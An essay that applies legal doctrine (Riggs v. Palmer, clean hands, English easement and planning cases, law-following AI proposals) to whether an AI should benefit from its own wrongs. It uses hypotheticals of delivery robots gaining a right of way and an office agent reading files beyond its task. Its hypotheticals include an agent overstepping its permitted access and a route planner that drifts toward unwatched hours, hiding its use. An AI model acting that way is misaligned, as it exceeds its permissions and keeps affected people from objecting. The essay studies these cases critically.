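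Other critics object that the principle is much narrower than it sounds. Kellogg (2009), in *Moral Generalism versus Legal Particularism*, points out that the *Riggs* court went straight from its maxims to an 1886 Supreme Court decision that a man who insured someone's life and then murdered him could not collect the insurance. On Kellogg's reading, *Riggs* extended that decision to wills, and Dworkin then paraphrased the result in the most general terms he could. Taken literally, "no one may profit from their own wrong" would stop any guilty defendant from pleading that the claim came too late or that the victim was partly to blame, though courts routinely allow both defences.

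The later New York decisions that Kellogg collects are cautious about applying the principle. In 1960, in *McConnell v. Commonwealth Pictures*, the Court of Appeals wrote that "not every minor wrongdoing" in carrying out a contract excuses the other side from paying. The court required a direct connection between the illegal act and the obligation, and added that "connection is a matter of degree". In 2002 it let a claim against Volkswagen go ahead over a crash in which the driver had been drunk. The robots' path is hard to judge by these decisions, because the connection between the trespass and the easement is as direct as it can be, but taking a few inches of lawn is a minor wrong.

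Kellogg also thinks *Riggs* was too easy a case to show that principles can settle hard ones. He imagines a will in which the grandfather acknowledges that the boy is an orphan with a "proclivity toward troubles with the law" and leaves him $5,000 towards rehabilitative education. The maxim would decide very little there, because the grandfather's wishes would be clear. Kellogg wants judges to work from the facts of particular disputes and to generalise only after many of them.

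### No fixed wording, and a principle for each side

Waldron objects that a legal principle has no authoritative text, because nobody enacts it. Lawyers therefore word it differently on different occasions, and in a complicated case the choice of wording can settle the outcome. He asks whether the principle in *Riggs* concerns crime, fraud, iniquity or moral turpitude. Some legislatures that have since tried to write it into statutes have had trouble deciding which kinds of killing to include. The case of a woman who killed a violent husband and stands to inherit her share of the family property is much harder than Elmer's.

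Earl's sentence contains four prohibitions, which apply differently to the robots' path. The company committed no fraud, since the robots crossed in full view, but it did take advantage of its own wrong. "Iniquity" seems a strong word for trampling a lawn, and a ban on founding *claims* on iniquity might not cover a company that keeps crossing without claiming anything. The ban on acquiring property by crime would not ordinarily apply, because trespassing in somebody's garden in England is usually a civil wrong and not a crime. Instructing an AI never to profit from its own wrongs would therefore leave most of the question unanswered.

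Waldron also argues that lawyers seldom find principles on only one side of a dispute. Judge Gray could appeal to the authority of statutes and to the idea that lawmakers must specify punishments explicitly, and Waldron thinks both can be made to sound as noble as Earl's maxims. He says *Riggs* was an easy case under the law of wills alone and became hard only when somebody raised the principle about wrongdoing. The company could also cite the principles that people should be able to rely on arrangements that have lasted for twenty years and that owners who never defend their rights should expect to lose them.

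Meyer's history suggests that this happened in *Riggs* itself. He argues that the majority could not tolerate Elmer serving about four years and then enjoying the farm, and that they chose their principles to reach the result they wanted. This account of their motives is a hypothesis, since their opinion did not mention the light sentence. It is documented, however, that most American state courts rejected the decision for its first thirty years.

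Waldron does not discuss AI, but his worry applies with some force to language models. A model can write a principled case for keeping the path, or for giving it up, in seconds. The eloquence of either case is poor evidence that it is right, particularly if the model's deployer has an interest in the answer. One precaution would be to decide beforehand which kinds of crossing count as wrongs and how serious they must be. Kellogg would presumably object that nobody can write such a list well until they have seen many cases.

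### Clean hands

The narrower doctrine of *clean hands* avoids some of these difficulties. Courts of equity developed remedies such as the injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, for cases where money was not enough. Under this doctrine, a court may refuse such a remedy to a claimant who acted wrongly in the matter at issue.

In *Keystone Driller Co. v. General Excavator Co.* (1933), a manufacturer of excavating machines sued its competitors for infringing its patents. The manufacturer's side had paid a man to keep quiet about a possible earlier use of one of the inventions, which might have invalidated that patent. The manufacturer won an earlier lawsuit in which that evidence did not come out, then cited the victory when it asked for injunctions against the new defendants. The United States Supreme Court held that the courts should not help the manufacturer. But it limited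 the doctrine to misconduct that has an "immediate and necessary relation" to the relief the claimant wants, so a court does not turn people away merely for behaving badly in other matters.

*Precision Instrument v. Automotive Maintenance Machinery* (1945) concerned patents on wrenches. Automotive discovered that a competing patent application was based on perjury. Instead of telling the Patent Office, it made a private settlement that gave it the application and a promise that the other side would not challenge Automotive's patents. It later sued the same people for infringement and breach of contract. The Supreme Court refused to help Automotive, even though the lie had come from the defendants' side. The Court did not award the patents to anyone else in either case.

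In *Ellerson v. Westcott* (1896), decided after *Riggs*, New York's highest court used equity differently, to do more than turn a claimant away. It held that a will would remain valid even if a beneficiary was proved to have killed the person who made it. The killer would take legal title to the property, but a court could forbid them to enjoy it in a separate action. Meyer considers this in many ways the most satisfactory solution, because it stopped a murderer from benefiting without bending the statute, but later judges largely ignored it.

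Suppose after twenty years the householder locks a gate across the robots' path and the company asks for an injunction to open it. The trespass is closely linked to the claim, as *Keystone* requires. But every easement of this kind grows out of use without permission, so a court that refused an injunction for that reason alone would have to refuse one every time, and the right would be worth little. Clean hands would be more likely to matter if the company had done something worse than cross, such as making the householder's letters disappear. Even then, the company would keep its easement, and the householder would only avoid an order to open the gate.

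An AI could borrow this approach without acting as a court. If the company asks an AI to draft its application for the right of way, and the AI's own routing produced the twenty years of use, the AI might decline and tell the company why. It would not have to decide who is entitled to the corner of the yard, or obstruct the path. The requirement of a close link would also limit what the AI declined to do, so it could go on planning the company's other routes and answering its post.

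### The argument applied to an AI

The case for declining such rights can be set out in four steps:

1. The AI's crossing was wrong.
2. The entitlement results from that crossing.
3. No one may profit from their own wrong.
4. So the AI should not take the benefit of the entitlement.

The robots' crossing was not wrong if the householder agreed to it, but silence is seldom agreement. The company's lawyers might also rely on the presumed grant. But a court presumes a grant in order to reach a result, and an AI that knows from the deeds and its own logs that none was ever made has no reason to believe in one.

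Intent is a harder problem. Elmer meant to kill his grandfather and meant to inherit. The routing software looks for short trips and may not represent whose garden it is crossing, let alone plan to acquire rights over it. In law this need not matter, because a person can trespass by honest mistake. The own-wrong principle does not always require a plan to gain anything either. In *Van Alstyne v. Tuffy*, a later New York case, the judge found no evidence that Tuffy had committed murder to get the property, and held that the people suing did not need to show that he had. But the wrong in that case was still murder. Elmer claimed at his trial that the poisoning was an accident, and if that had been true, far fewer people would have objected to his inheriting the farm.

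The reason for giving up a gain should therefore be stronger the more somebody knew. The contracts agent's instruction named one folder, and its working notes might even show that it noticed the contracts were in another. With the robots, the company is more likely to be the one that knew. Once a manager has seen from the logs that the route is creeping into the yard and has left the software alone, the encroachment is the company's choice, whatever was happening inside the robots. If nobody knew or could reasonably have known, "wrong" doesn't describe what happened very well, and the case for giving up the path has to rest mainly on something else, such as the householder's loss.

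**Did the entitlement result from the crossing?** The easement clearly did, since it consists only of twenty years of crossings and the legal effect given to them. The office permission is less clear, because an administrator's decision came between the agent's reading and its right to read. An intervening step does not always break the connection. The New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* summarises a case in which the victim's estate would have passed to the killer only through his wife, after she had died too, and the court still barred him from inheriting. The administrator wrote "existing use" into the policy because that use already existed, so the agent's reading did produce the permission.

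The firm might have opened the contracts to any agent that reconciled invoices if somebody had asked. If so, the agent's overstepping gained it only a year's early access. New York judges face a similar problem when one spouse kills the other and the two owned their home together. In *Cardozo v Wlasiuk*, the judge took it as settled that the killer may not gain an *increased* interest through the killing, but found that 115 years after *Riggs* the state's law still had no clear answer on what interest the killer keeps.

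The connection between a wrong and a benefit also weakens as more steps separate them. The company may have won a supermarket contract because its deliveries were quick, hired thirty people and moved to larger premises. Calling all of that the profit of a trespass would be far-fetched, although the path played some part in it.

The principle that no one may profit from their own wrong is false as a universal statement, and Dworkin, who did more than anyone to make it famous, said so. English judges have also had to decide how far it applies to rights gained by the passage of time. The argument can still use the weaker claim that there is a reason against letting someone profit from their own wrong, but this weakens its conclusion too. The AI has a reason not to take the benefit, and it has to weigh that reason against others, including the deployer's legal right and the plans that people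 have made around the path.

Elmer did the killing and stood to get the farm. With an AI, the wrong and the profit belong to different parties. The robots crossed the yard, but the company gains the right of way, which does not benefit the robots in any ordinary sense. If we judged them separately, we could say that neither had profited from its own wrong, and any company could escape the principle by having software do its trespassing.

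In *McConnell*, a film company hired a man to obtain distribution rights, and he got them by bribing an employee of the studio, apparently without the film company's knowledge. The court rejected his claim for his commission, and the film company kept both the rights and the money it would have owed him. An AI has no commission to lose, so a rule that penalised only the agent would accomplish nothing.

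It makes more sense to treat the robots as the company's means of getting about, so that both the wrong and the profit are the company's. This also keeps the company responsible over twenty years, during which it would replace every robot and rewrite the software several times. It would be odd if each update erased the earlier wrong. A company that at first knew nothing can still commit a wrong of its own, as Automotive did when it discovered somebody else's perjury and used it. A manager who discovers the creeping route and responds by saving the logs for a future claim is in much the same position.

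The AI's own part is then closer to complicity, because it must decide whether to help its deployer turn an encroachment the AI itself made into a lasting advantage. People recognise a duty of this kind. A surveyor who realised he had drawn a boundary in the wrong place would be uneasy about giving evidence for the client who gained from the mistake, even if the client was now legally in the right.

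The argument is strongest against claiming a right, because the AI would have to use a record of its own trespasses as evidence. It is weaker against relying on a right that already exists. Judge Gray's complaint about unauthorised penalties applies there, since an AI that rerouted the robots on its own initiative would impose a burden that no court had ordered. It could instead raise the matter with the company and let the company decide.

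The principle also does not determine who should have the benefit instead. Waldron observes that Elmer's aunts got the farm, though no one supposed they had a right to it. In the yard example, the natural answer is the householder. But if the house has been sold, the new owner may have paid less for it because of the robots, and would then receive a windfall if the company gave up the path.

Timing also affects the argument. Earl maintained that he was only stopping Elmer from acquiring something, and in the nineteenth year an AI can do the same without much harm to the company. It can keep the robots out of the yard, or prompt the company to ask the householder for permission, which would stop further crossings from counting towards a right. The company would lose a short cut, or at least the chance of a permanent one, but not a right, because it does not yet have one.

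## When the law lets a wrongdoer keep what time has given

Once the robots have crossed the yard for twenty years, the company can rely on a rule that turns old trespasses into a right. The householder may object that nobody should profit from their own wrong. English judges considered that objection in three decisions between 2004 and 2015. They upheld rights of way gained through driving that was a crime, and they let a squatter count weeks when living in the house was allegedly a crime. But they refused to protect a man who had disguised his house as a barn. The cases did not concern AI, but the judges' reasons for treating the barn differently help to distinguish the ways a robot might come to cross a yard.

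### A right of way over Newtown Common

Newtown Common covers 144 acres near Newbury, and the owners of most of the houses along its edge can reach their homes by car only on tracks across the common. They and earlier owners had driven on the tracks openly and without permission for decades, although driving on the common "without lawful authority" had been an offence since January 1928. A company called Bakewell Management bought the common in 1997 and sued the owners of 28 properties. According to the judges' speeches in Estates Gazette's *Bakewell Management Ltd v Brandwood and others*, the company wanted to make the householders pay to use the tracks rather than stop them from driving there.

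Bakewell relied on *Hanning v Top Deck Travel*, in which the Court of Appeal held in 1993 that nobody can gain an easement by doing something a statute prohibits. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, overruled *Hanning* and found for the householders.

Lord Scott explained why in paragraph 39. When courts recognise an easement by long use, they presume that the owner granted it, and that grant must be one the owner could lawfully have made. The owner of Newtown Common could have authorised the driving, and a driver with that authority committed no offence, so the presumed grant would have been lawful. In paragraph 46 he noted that both sides accepted that long trespass can create an easement. "That is how prescription operates," he wrote. An offence that consists only of lacking the owner's permission seemed to him much closer to trespass than to other crimes. In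 his notes in *Easements*, the barrister Timothy Fancourt takes Lord Scott to mean that only unavoidably illegal conduct prevents a person from gaining an easement.

Lord Walker agreed, and stressed that the owner could give or refuse permission as it liked, and charge for it. But he said in paragraph 59 that the residents had been committing an offence by driving, though a minor one, because whether an act is criminal depends on the position when it happens. An AI could treat the robots' path in the same way, by accepting that the company now has a right of way while still recording the earlier crossings as trespasses.

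Lord Walker drew a contrast with older cases in which the owner had no power to permit the use. An 1812 Act let a highway surveyor rent out the grass on some fenland roads for grazing sheep but prohibited other animals. People grazed horses and cattle there for more than 60 years, at some risk to the drains, but gained no right to do so because the surveyor could never have granted one. In a later dispute over an access way across commons, also reported in Estates Gazette, the court accepted that even 40 years of use would create no right for the same reason.

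Asking who could have given permission can also be useful outside land law, although no English rule gives anyone a right to read files merely because they have read them for long enough. In the office example, the firm could have allowed the agent to read the firm's contracts, but it could not have released itself from a promise of confidentiality to its suppliers. If the agent's reading broke such a promise, by analogy with *Bakewell* the firm could not put that right by tolerating it, however long.

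### Squatting that became a crime

The Court of Appeal's *R Best v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015) describes how a man called Best noticed an empty, vandalised house in 1997 while working on a nearby property in Newbury Park. He learned that the owner had died and that nobody had seen her son since 1996. Best mended the roof, replaced ceilings, doors and windows, plastered the walls, and by his own account treated the house as his from 2001. He moved in at the end of January 2012. On 1 September that year, it became a crime to live in a residential building after entering it as a trespasser. On 27 November, Best applied to become the registered owner because he had possessed the house for ten years.

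The Chief Land Registrar cancelled the application because Best had been committing a crime for the last twelve weeks of those ten years. The Court of Appeal held that this did not matter. The Estates Gazette case note *R (on the application of Best) v Chief Land Registrar* sets out the reasoning of Lord Justice Sales, who gave the main judgment. Adverse possession always starts from a trespass, and the law already gave more weight to getting abandoned land used, and to having clear rules about who owns it, than to stopping trespassers from benefiting. Parliament had created the new offence mainly to help owners get back into their houses, and nothing suggested that it also meant to change who could acquire title.

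Best had won less than this might suggest, because the owner's side could still oppose his application. Martin Dixon discussed an earlier ruling in Best's favour in *Criminal Squatting and Adverse Possession*, and wrote that an objection would probably defeat Best in the end.

Sales left open whether crime could ever affect a claim. Nearly Legal's *Illegal occupation is no bar to adverse possession* (2015) quotes him reserving his opinion on a squatter who bribes a police officer not to remove him, and on one who murders the owner to stop him from reclaiming the house. He did not need to decide either case, because Best had done neither.

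### A house disguised as a barn

Alan Beesley bought 22 acres of green belt land in Hertfordshire, where he knew the council would not let him build a house. He asked for permission to build a hay barn instead, and got it. In 2002 he put up a building with metal walls and a roller-shutter door. It looked like a barn from outside but had three bedrooms, a study and a gym inside. He and his wife moved in that August. At the time, planning law prevented councils from acting against an unauthorised house after four years. Six days after the four years were up, Beesley applied for a certificate that his use of the building as a house was lawful. At the inquiry he admitted that the barn applications had been a ruse, made solely to obtain the certificate four years later.

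The planning inspector gave Beesley the certificate. The dispute reached the UK Supreme Court as *Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government and another v Welwyn Hatfield Borough Council* (2011), and all seven justices ruled for the council. They did so partly on the technical ground that the rule Beesley relied on covered a *change* in the use of a building, and his building had been a house from the start. That ground was enough to decide the case, and Lord Mance acknowledged in paragraph 31 that he did not strictly need to discuss the deception. He discussed it because the question was important, and none of the other justices disagreed with his answer.

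In paragraph 54, Lord Mance reasoned that Parliament must have thought of the four-year limit as a period in which a council would normally discover an unlawful building, and after which the general interest in planning control should give way to the existing state of affairs. In his view, that rationale does not cover an owner who prevents the discovery by deliberately making false statements. In paragraph 55, he found it inconceivable that an owner who bribed or threatened a planning officer into ignoring a house for four years could then rely on the limit. He also very much doubted that an owner could rely on it after falsely assuring the council that the four years were not up and that the use would stop before they were. He concluded in paragraph 56 that Beesley would profit directly from his deception if it entitled him to resist enforcement.

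Beesley's deception was not an identifiable crime under the law of the time, but Lord Mance held that it did not have to be one to count against him. So a court may refuse to overlook a lie that is not a crime, even though it may overlook a crime, as it did in *Best*.

It is less clear how the judges would treat someone who hides a building without lying about it. Beesley had also failed to register for council tax, kept off the electoral roll at that address and lived quietly behind a locked gate. In paragraph 44, Lord Mance was willing to assume that this conduct alone would not have deprived him of the time limit's protection. Lord Rodger took a broader view in paragraphs 61 to 63. He thought the limit must rest on the idea that the change had been "there for all to see", and he relied on Beesley's concealment over the whole four years.

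### If the scheme exists to legitimise unlawful building

The government supported Beesley, and its lawyers had a good argument. Time limits in planning law apply only to people who have broken planning law. Parliament deliberately makes their unlawful buildings lawful after enough years, so that people can be certain of their legal position. If judges could refuse this protection because the owner had done wrong, they would be refusing it for what Parliament had decided to forgive.

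Lord Brown, who set out the argument in paragraph 72, admitted that it had troubled him at first. He agreed in paragraph 73 that no *broad* principle against wrongdoers could fit into the scheme. But he pointed out that the people who benefit from the scheme range from builders who never knew they needed permission to people who plan an elaborate deception, and he thought a court could refuse to help the deceivers without upsetting everyone else's position.

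Lord Brown used two earlier cases to explain where he would stop. In one, a company broke up vehicles on a site without planning permission or a waste licence. Operating without the licence was an offence, but it had nothing to do with how the company escaped planning enforcement, and the company kept its protection. In the other, a Mrs Brown of Bognor Regis built an extension that her permission reserved for a dependent relative. The relative never occupied it, and Mrs Brown used it as part of her own house for eight years before letting it to students. Lord Brown thought she had broken the rules much as many people do when they let out part of a house. Nobody suggested she had planned the breach from the start or disguised it, so he thought she should keep her protection too. In paragraph 84 he added that, as the law then stood, courts should use the own-wrong principle against a planning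 time limit only in highly exceptional circumstances.

Lord Brown's answer depends heavily on how dishonest Beesley was. Lord Mance looks instead at how the dishonesty was connected to the time limit, which is easier to apply to an AI. We can usually find out whether something a routing program did stopped the householder from discovering the crossings, but it is hard to say how shocking the program's conduct was. Lord Brown's caution is still needed, because most people who encroach would prefer that nobody noticed. If that preference were enough to defeat a claim, the time limits would protect hardly anyone.

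### Which wrongs the passage of time can cure

A time rule presupposes some wrongs. Adverse possession requires trespass, and planning enforcement needs a time limit only because people build without permission. The driving in *Bakewell* and the squatting in *Best* were wrongs of this kind, even though each was also a crime. Other wrongs take away the owner's chance to respond, as Beesley's false applications did and as a bribe to the officer who might have evicted a squatter would. Time rules don't depend on these wrongs, and are difficult to justify when someone has committed them. The owner's claim ends because the owner had long enough to act, and a deceived or threatened owner has not really had that time.

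Older rules make much the same distinction. A person cannot gain an easement by force or secrecy, both of which interfere with the owner's ability to object. Lord Mance noted that courts had long ago refused to apply limitation periods for ordinary lawsuits where a wrongdoer had fraudulently concealed the wrong, even though the statutes contained no such exception.

No English court has laid down the distinction as a test for every time rule. Sales only reserved his opinion about bribery and murder, and Lord Mance was discussing planning. If a squatter killed the owner, a court might refuse the squatter the house because the murder stopped the owner from reclaiming it, or simply because it was murder. These two explanations lead to different results if the squatter instead murders a visiting plumber in a quarrel about the bill. That murder has nothing to do with the owner's silence, so by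 the reasoning in the waste licence case the squatter would go to prison but keep the claim to the house.

Time rules exist for reasons besides the owner's chance to respond. Sales emphasised the certainty these rules give people who deal in land, especially land with no register of title. That reason would still apply to someone who bought the depot without knowing that the company had lied to the householder fifteen years earlier.

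### How the law has changed

Parliament soon gave councils a way to act against concealed buildings after the time limit has passed. The *Localism Act 2011* added a procedure to the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990* that came into force in April 2012. Estates Gazette's *Concealed breaches of planning control and planning enforcement orders* describes it as partly a reaction to Beesley's case. A council can ask magistrates for a planning enforcement order, which they may grant if somebody has probably concealed the breach deliberately, "to any extent", and if they consider the order just. The council then has one year to take enforcement action. This remedy fits the rationale in *Welwyn Hatfield* well, because it restores some of the enforcement time that the council lost through the concealment.

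The procedure also covers people who hide a building without lying about it. New Forest District Council's *Deliberate concealment* says that the council must prove positive steps to conceal the building, since not mentioning it is not enough. Peter Dixon (2017), in *Deliberate Concealment*, describes a couple who built a home called Squirrel Cottage without permission in 2008. The council investigated complaints about "a timber building" but found no evidence that anyone was living there until many years later. The couple argued that they could not have concealed something the council knew about. The High Court still upheld the enforcement order, so an authority can know that a building exists and yet have its use as a home concealed from it.

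The new procedure did not replace the principle in *Welwyn Hatfield*. Two landowners who had concealed their breaches argued that it had, but they lost in joined appeals in 2015, noted in Estates Gazette. Parliament has also lengthened the four-year time limits in England to ten years, through the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023. The change took effect on 25 April 2024, but the old limits still apply to houses finished or converted before that date.

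The UK Supreme Court changed the general law on illegality in *Patel (Respondent) v Mirza (Appellant)* (2016). Patel had given Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price with inside information. The bets never took place, and Mirza did not return the money. The court held that Patel could recover it. As the court explained in a later judgment, the majority abandoned the old test, under which claimants lost if they had to rely on their own illegal conduct to prove their case. Judges now weigh the policies at stake and ask whether refusing the claim would be proportionate. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Supreme Court restates the illegality defence* (2016), they must start by considering the purpose of the law that the claimant broke.

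*Best* is probably still good law after this change, because Sales had already compared the purpose of the squatting offence with the purposes of adverse possession, and courts have continued to cite the decision. The emphasis on proportionality could matter in smaller cases. If an employee of the company once told the householder a minor lie about delivery times, a judge would be unlikely to think the company should therefore lose a path it had used openly for twenty years.

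### Five versions of the robots' path

If the robots cross openly in daylight, past the householder's window, the case law clearly allows the company to claim an easement after twenty years. The company trespassed, but the rule on easements presupposes trespass, and *Bakewell* confirms that even a minor offence would not defeat the claim if the householder could have permitted the crossing. The only complication is that the route shifts over time, and each new strip needs its own twenty years of use.

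A company that sent its delivery robots across a householder's land at three in the morning so that nobody would see them would gain no easement, because its use would be secret. The result might be different if the robots crossed at night because a bakery needed its flour by five, and if they had lights and beeped as they went, since an attentive householder would then find out about them. If the route planner instead learns from complaints and gradually moves the crossings to hours when nobody complains, a court might hesitate to call the concealment deliberate, because no employee chose secrecy. But the householder has lost the chance to object, just as if a manager had planned it. An AI that can tell from its own records that it is avoiding complaints rather than harm has good reason to regard its use of the path as secret. That would take the reasoning in *Welwyn Hatfield* further than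 the judges did, because Lord Mance was concerned with deliberate falsehoods.

Suppose the householder writes to ask whether the robots are crossing the yard, and the company falsely replies that they keep to its own land. This is very close to Lord Mance's example of the owner who gives the council a false assurance. *Welwyn Hatfield* was about planning permission, so a court would have to extend it to private rights of way, but that would be a short step. It would be a longer step if the answer came from a customer-service chatbot that had simply got the facts wrong. The householder would still be misled and might stop asking, but nobody would have lied. At the least, the company should not count the years in which the householder was relying on its mistake. If it discovers the error and doesn't correct it, its position becomes much more like Beesley's.

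None of the three decisions covers robots that take a few inches from each of three hundred gardens, or an agent that opens one extra folder in each of forty accounts. The crossings are visible and nobody lies about them. Each owner could object, but objecting would be more trouble than the crossing itself. An English court would probably say that this is how time limits work. One judge remarked in Mrs Brown's case that discovering a breach may be a matter of time and chance, but that Parliament had still chosen the shorter limit.

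There is a reasonable argument for going further. Lord Mance suggested in paragraph 18 that the limit for building work was as short as four years partly because new buildings are usually easy to spot. If lawmakers consider ease of discovery when they set a period, one that was long enough for the wrongs they had in mind may be too short for wrongs that are much harder to notice or contest. The twenty-year period for paths dates from long before delivery robots. In Squirrel Cottage, the council knew about a timber building but not that it was a home. Similarly, a householder may know about the robots but not that their path moves every month. However, the owners of Squirrel Cottage had hidden something, while the robots' owner may have hidden nothing. An AI that refused to count such crossings would be applying the rationale of the cases but not their result. It would also need to limit that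 refusal, since almost any minor encroachment is more trouble to contest than to ignore. One possible limit is to disregard the years of silence only where the AI or its deployer could see the whole pattern and the landowners could not.

**Crossing by honest mistake.** If the company's map puts the boundary a metre too far into the yard, the robots trespass without anyone realising. The company can still gain a right. A person claiming land by adverse possession does not have to show an intention to infringe the owner's rights, according to a decision reported in Estates Gazette. In another case reported there, a man who believed he already owned a small triangle of land in Kent lost his claim at trial and then won on appeal. Both cases concerned possession, but there is no obvious reason to be harder on someone who uses a path by mistake. Lord Brown's range of wrongdoers likewise begins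 with builders who never knew they needed permission.

If someone notices the error in the twelfth year, the company's silence would probably not count as concealment, at least by the standard that New Forest applies to buildings. But if the householder then asks where the boundary is, the company can no longer claim that sending the old map was a mistake.

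## The case for deferring to the law as it stands

In most of these versions, an English court would let the company keep the robots' path. Perhaps that should settle the matter for an AI too. On this view, an AI treats as binding any entitlement the law now recognises, however it arose, and leaves legislatures and courts to decide whether that entitlement should exist. Lawyers call the law in force *positive law*, to distinguish it from the law as someone thinks it should be.

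An AI that took this view would still check whether the robots had crossed openly, and would disregard only the parts of the history that a court would disregard. It could also say that the twenty-year rule was unfair, or help the householder write to an MP about it. But until the law changed, it would accept that the company had a right of way.

On this view, the robots are trespassing for the first twenty years, and an AI that respected the householder's legal rights would keep them out of the yard. If it always succeeded, the company would never gain an easement. The question therefore comes up only when something has gone wrong, such as a bad map, a fault in an earlier version of the software, or a manager who overruled the AI. Once the twenty years have passed, the AI may cross a yard it had to avoid the day before. Any time limit creates an abrupt change like this, which looks arbitrary,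 but it also gives both sides a date they can work out for themselves.

### Proposals for law-abiding AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. They focus on future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent would be loyal to its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, but would refuse to break the law on their behalf. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and worry that a government staffed by henchmen would be more prone to tyranny, because henchmen may follow unlawful orders more willingly than human officials do. Suing the government afterwards may not help much, since legal immunities often protect the state and its agents.

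Older proposals of this kind involved translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read laws in ordinary language, so future agents should be able to look up the law, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Some of the same people, writing with others in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), more tentatively call law-following AI "plausibly desirable".

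A broader survey, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), covers ways to design AI systems around legal rules, principles and methods. The laws it lists that an AI might follow include property law and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass. Since AI systems do not currently have legal duties, Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI could follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place. The robots would then stay out of the yard because a human courier would have to. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with the law as a "lower bound" that is necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI.

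The view described above goes further than either proposal by holding that the law should settle who is entitled to what. Both proposals mainly concern what an AI must not do, and an AI could avoid every illegal act while still having an opinion about whether its deployer should use a particular right.

Law-following would still make a large difference at the start of the twenty years. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, quotes O'Keefe and colleagues on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. This law assumes that human agents must obey the law themselves, which helps to stop principals from "unjustly benefitting" from harms their agents cause to other people. A courier whose manager told him to cut through the yard every day might refuse, partly because the householder could sue him personally. A robot would not refuse for that reason,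 so a company can arrange twenty years of trespass more easily with robots than with couriers.

### Why leave contested titles to the law

People disagree about what justice requires in cases like the yard. The householder may think the company stole the corner. The company's manager may think twenty years gave anyone who minded plenty of time to complain, and a neighbour may mostly care about getting parcels by noon. They would also disagree about how many years should create a right, and no moral theory implies that it should be twenty. Kolt and colleagues observe that even when people disagree about whether an act is right, there is often a formal process for deciding whether it is lawful. The householder can lose at the tribunal and still believe the company behaved badly, but after the ruling everyone knows whether the householder may lock the gate.

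An AI that decided the matter by its own moral view would only add another opinion to the dispute, and one with little public authority, because an AI's values come largely from its developer. Kolt and colleagues object that companies choose these values with little public input, whereas democratic lawmaking is at least in principle open to the people it affects. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise argue that aligning AI with law is more legitimate than aligning it with values. If a garden assistant blocked the robots' path because the path was unfair by its developer's standards, a software company that neither neighbour had dealt with would in effect have decided who could cross the yard.

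The assistant would also often know less than a tribunal. Its old photographs might show robots on the lawn, but not the deed in the company's safe showing that a previous owner sold the right of way for £500. A tribunal would hear from the company before deciding.

Mistakes would add up if many people used the same assistant. Suppose it reviews 10,000 established paths, of which 200 began as encroachments that it ought to undo, and it judges each path correctly 95% of the time. It would block 190 of the 200, but it would also block 490 of the other 9,800, so it should have left alone 72% of the paths it blocked. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a fairly accurate judge looks for a few flawed rights among many sound ones.

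Deferring to the law also makes an AI easier to predict. Someone thinking of buying the depot can ask a solicitor whether the right of way is valid, but the solicitor can't say whether the next version of a language model will honour it. The law also changes, but legislatures usually publish the changes and say what happens to existing rights, as Parliament did when it kept the old planning limits for houses already finished.

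An AI that deferred to the law would not have to reward every wrongdoer, since the law gives no easement for secret crossings and did not protect Beesley's disguised house. The rule on long use already accounts for the trespass and still puts certainty first after twenty years. If an AI then withholds the path because of the trespass, it counts the trespass twice and imposes a penalty that no legislature has authorised, which was Judge Gray's complaint in *Riggs*.

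These arguments are very persuasive when an AI is tempted to undo someone else's right. They are weaker when an AI is advising the company on whether to use its own right, because the company can choose a longer route without a common public standard.

### Unjust laws

Kolt and colleagues do not think an AI should obey every law. They say a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about laws that are not openly immoral but reflect or worsen inequality, such as a tax law that harms most of the population but that nobody has challenged, or one that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it.

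They see serious risks in letting AI systems choose which laws to follow, because this could make the law less certain, lead to it being applied unequally and eventually erode the rule of law. They suggest aligning AI with international human rights as one possible response, including where a country's own law violates those rights. But they warn against building systems that never resist the law, because people sometimes have good reasons to break it, as when a driver speeds in a medical emergency.

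The twenty-year rule is very different from the laws that Kolt and colleagues would have an AI disobey. It applies to rich and poor, and a householder who knows about it can prevent a right arising, for example by giving the company permission. But people who have never heard of the rule and cannot afford a solicitor are probably more likely to lose by it. That is a reason to reform the rule, or for AI assistants to tell householders about it, but hardly a reason for an AI to treat it as void.

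### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, includes a section headed "Comply with applicable laws". It also forbids a model to adopt goals of its own, such as "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". A model that followed these instructions would not try to right an old wrong by walling off the robots' path. It could politely raise the matter with the user but would respect the user's decision. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention legality.

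The 2025 text can be stricter than the law about an agent's access to data. It requires the agent and its user to share an understanding of what the agent may do and which data it may use. The agent must keep to these limits "unless explicitly updated and approved by the original user or developer". In the office example, the new access policy lets the agent's account open the supplier contracts, but the person who asked it to reconcile the invoices may never have widened the task. If so, the agent should ask before opening the contracts.

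OpenAI also gives a model's own earlier messages no authority as instructions. By the same reasoning, an agent could not widen its task by citing its own logs. OpenAI presents its limits on agents as a way to avoid serious misunderstandings, but combined with the rule on earlier messages, they would also stop an agent from gaining authority by overstepping.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It makes the rule of law one of many things for Claude to weigh. To judge whether someone's power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether they gained it by a process widely recognised as fair, whether it remains subject to checks, and whether they exercise it openly. Claude can also support checks and balances even where the law does not require them. Although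 these passages are about people seizing extreme power rather than companies acquiring garden paths, they treat how someone gained a power as relevant even where the law does not. The current-law view would not allow this.

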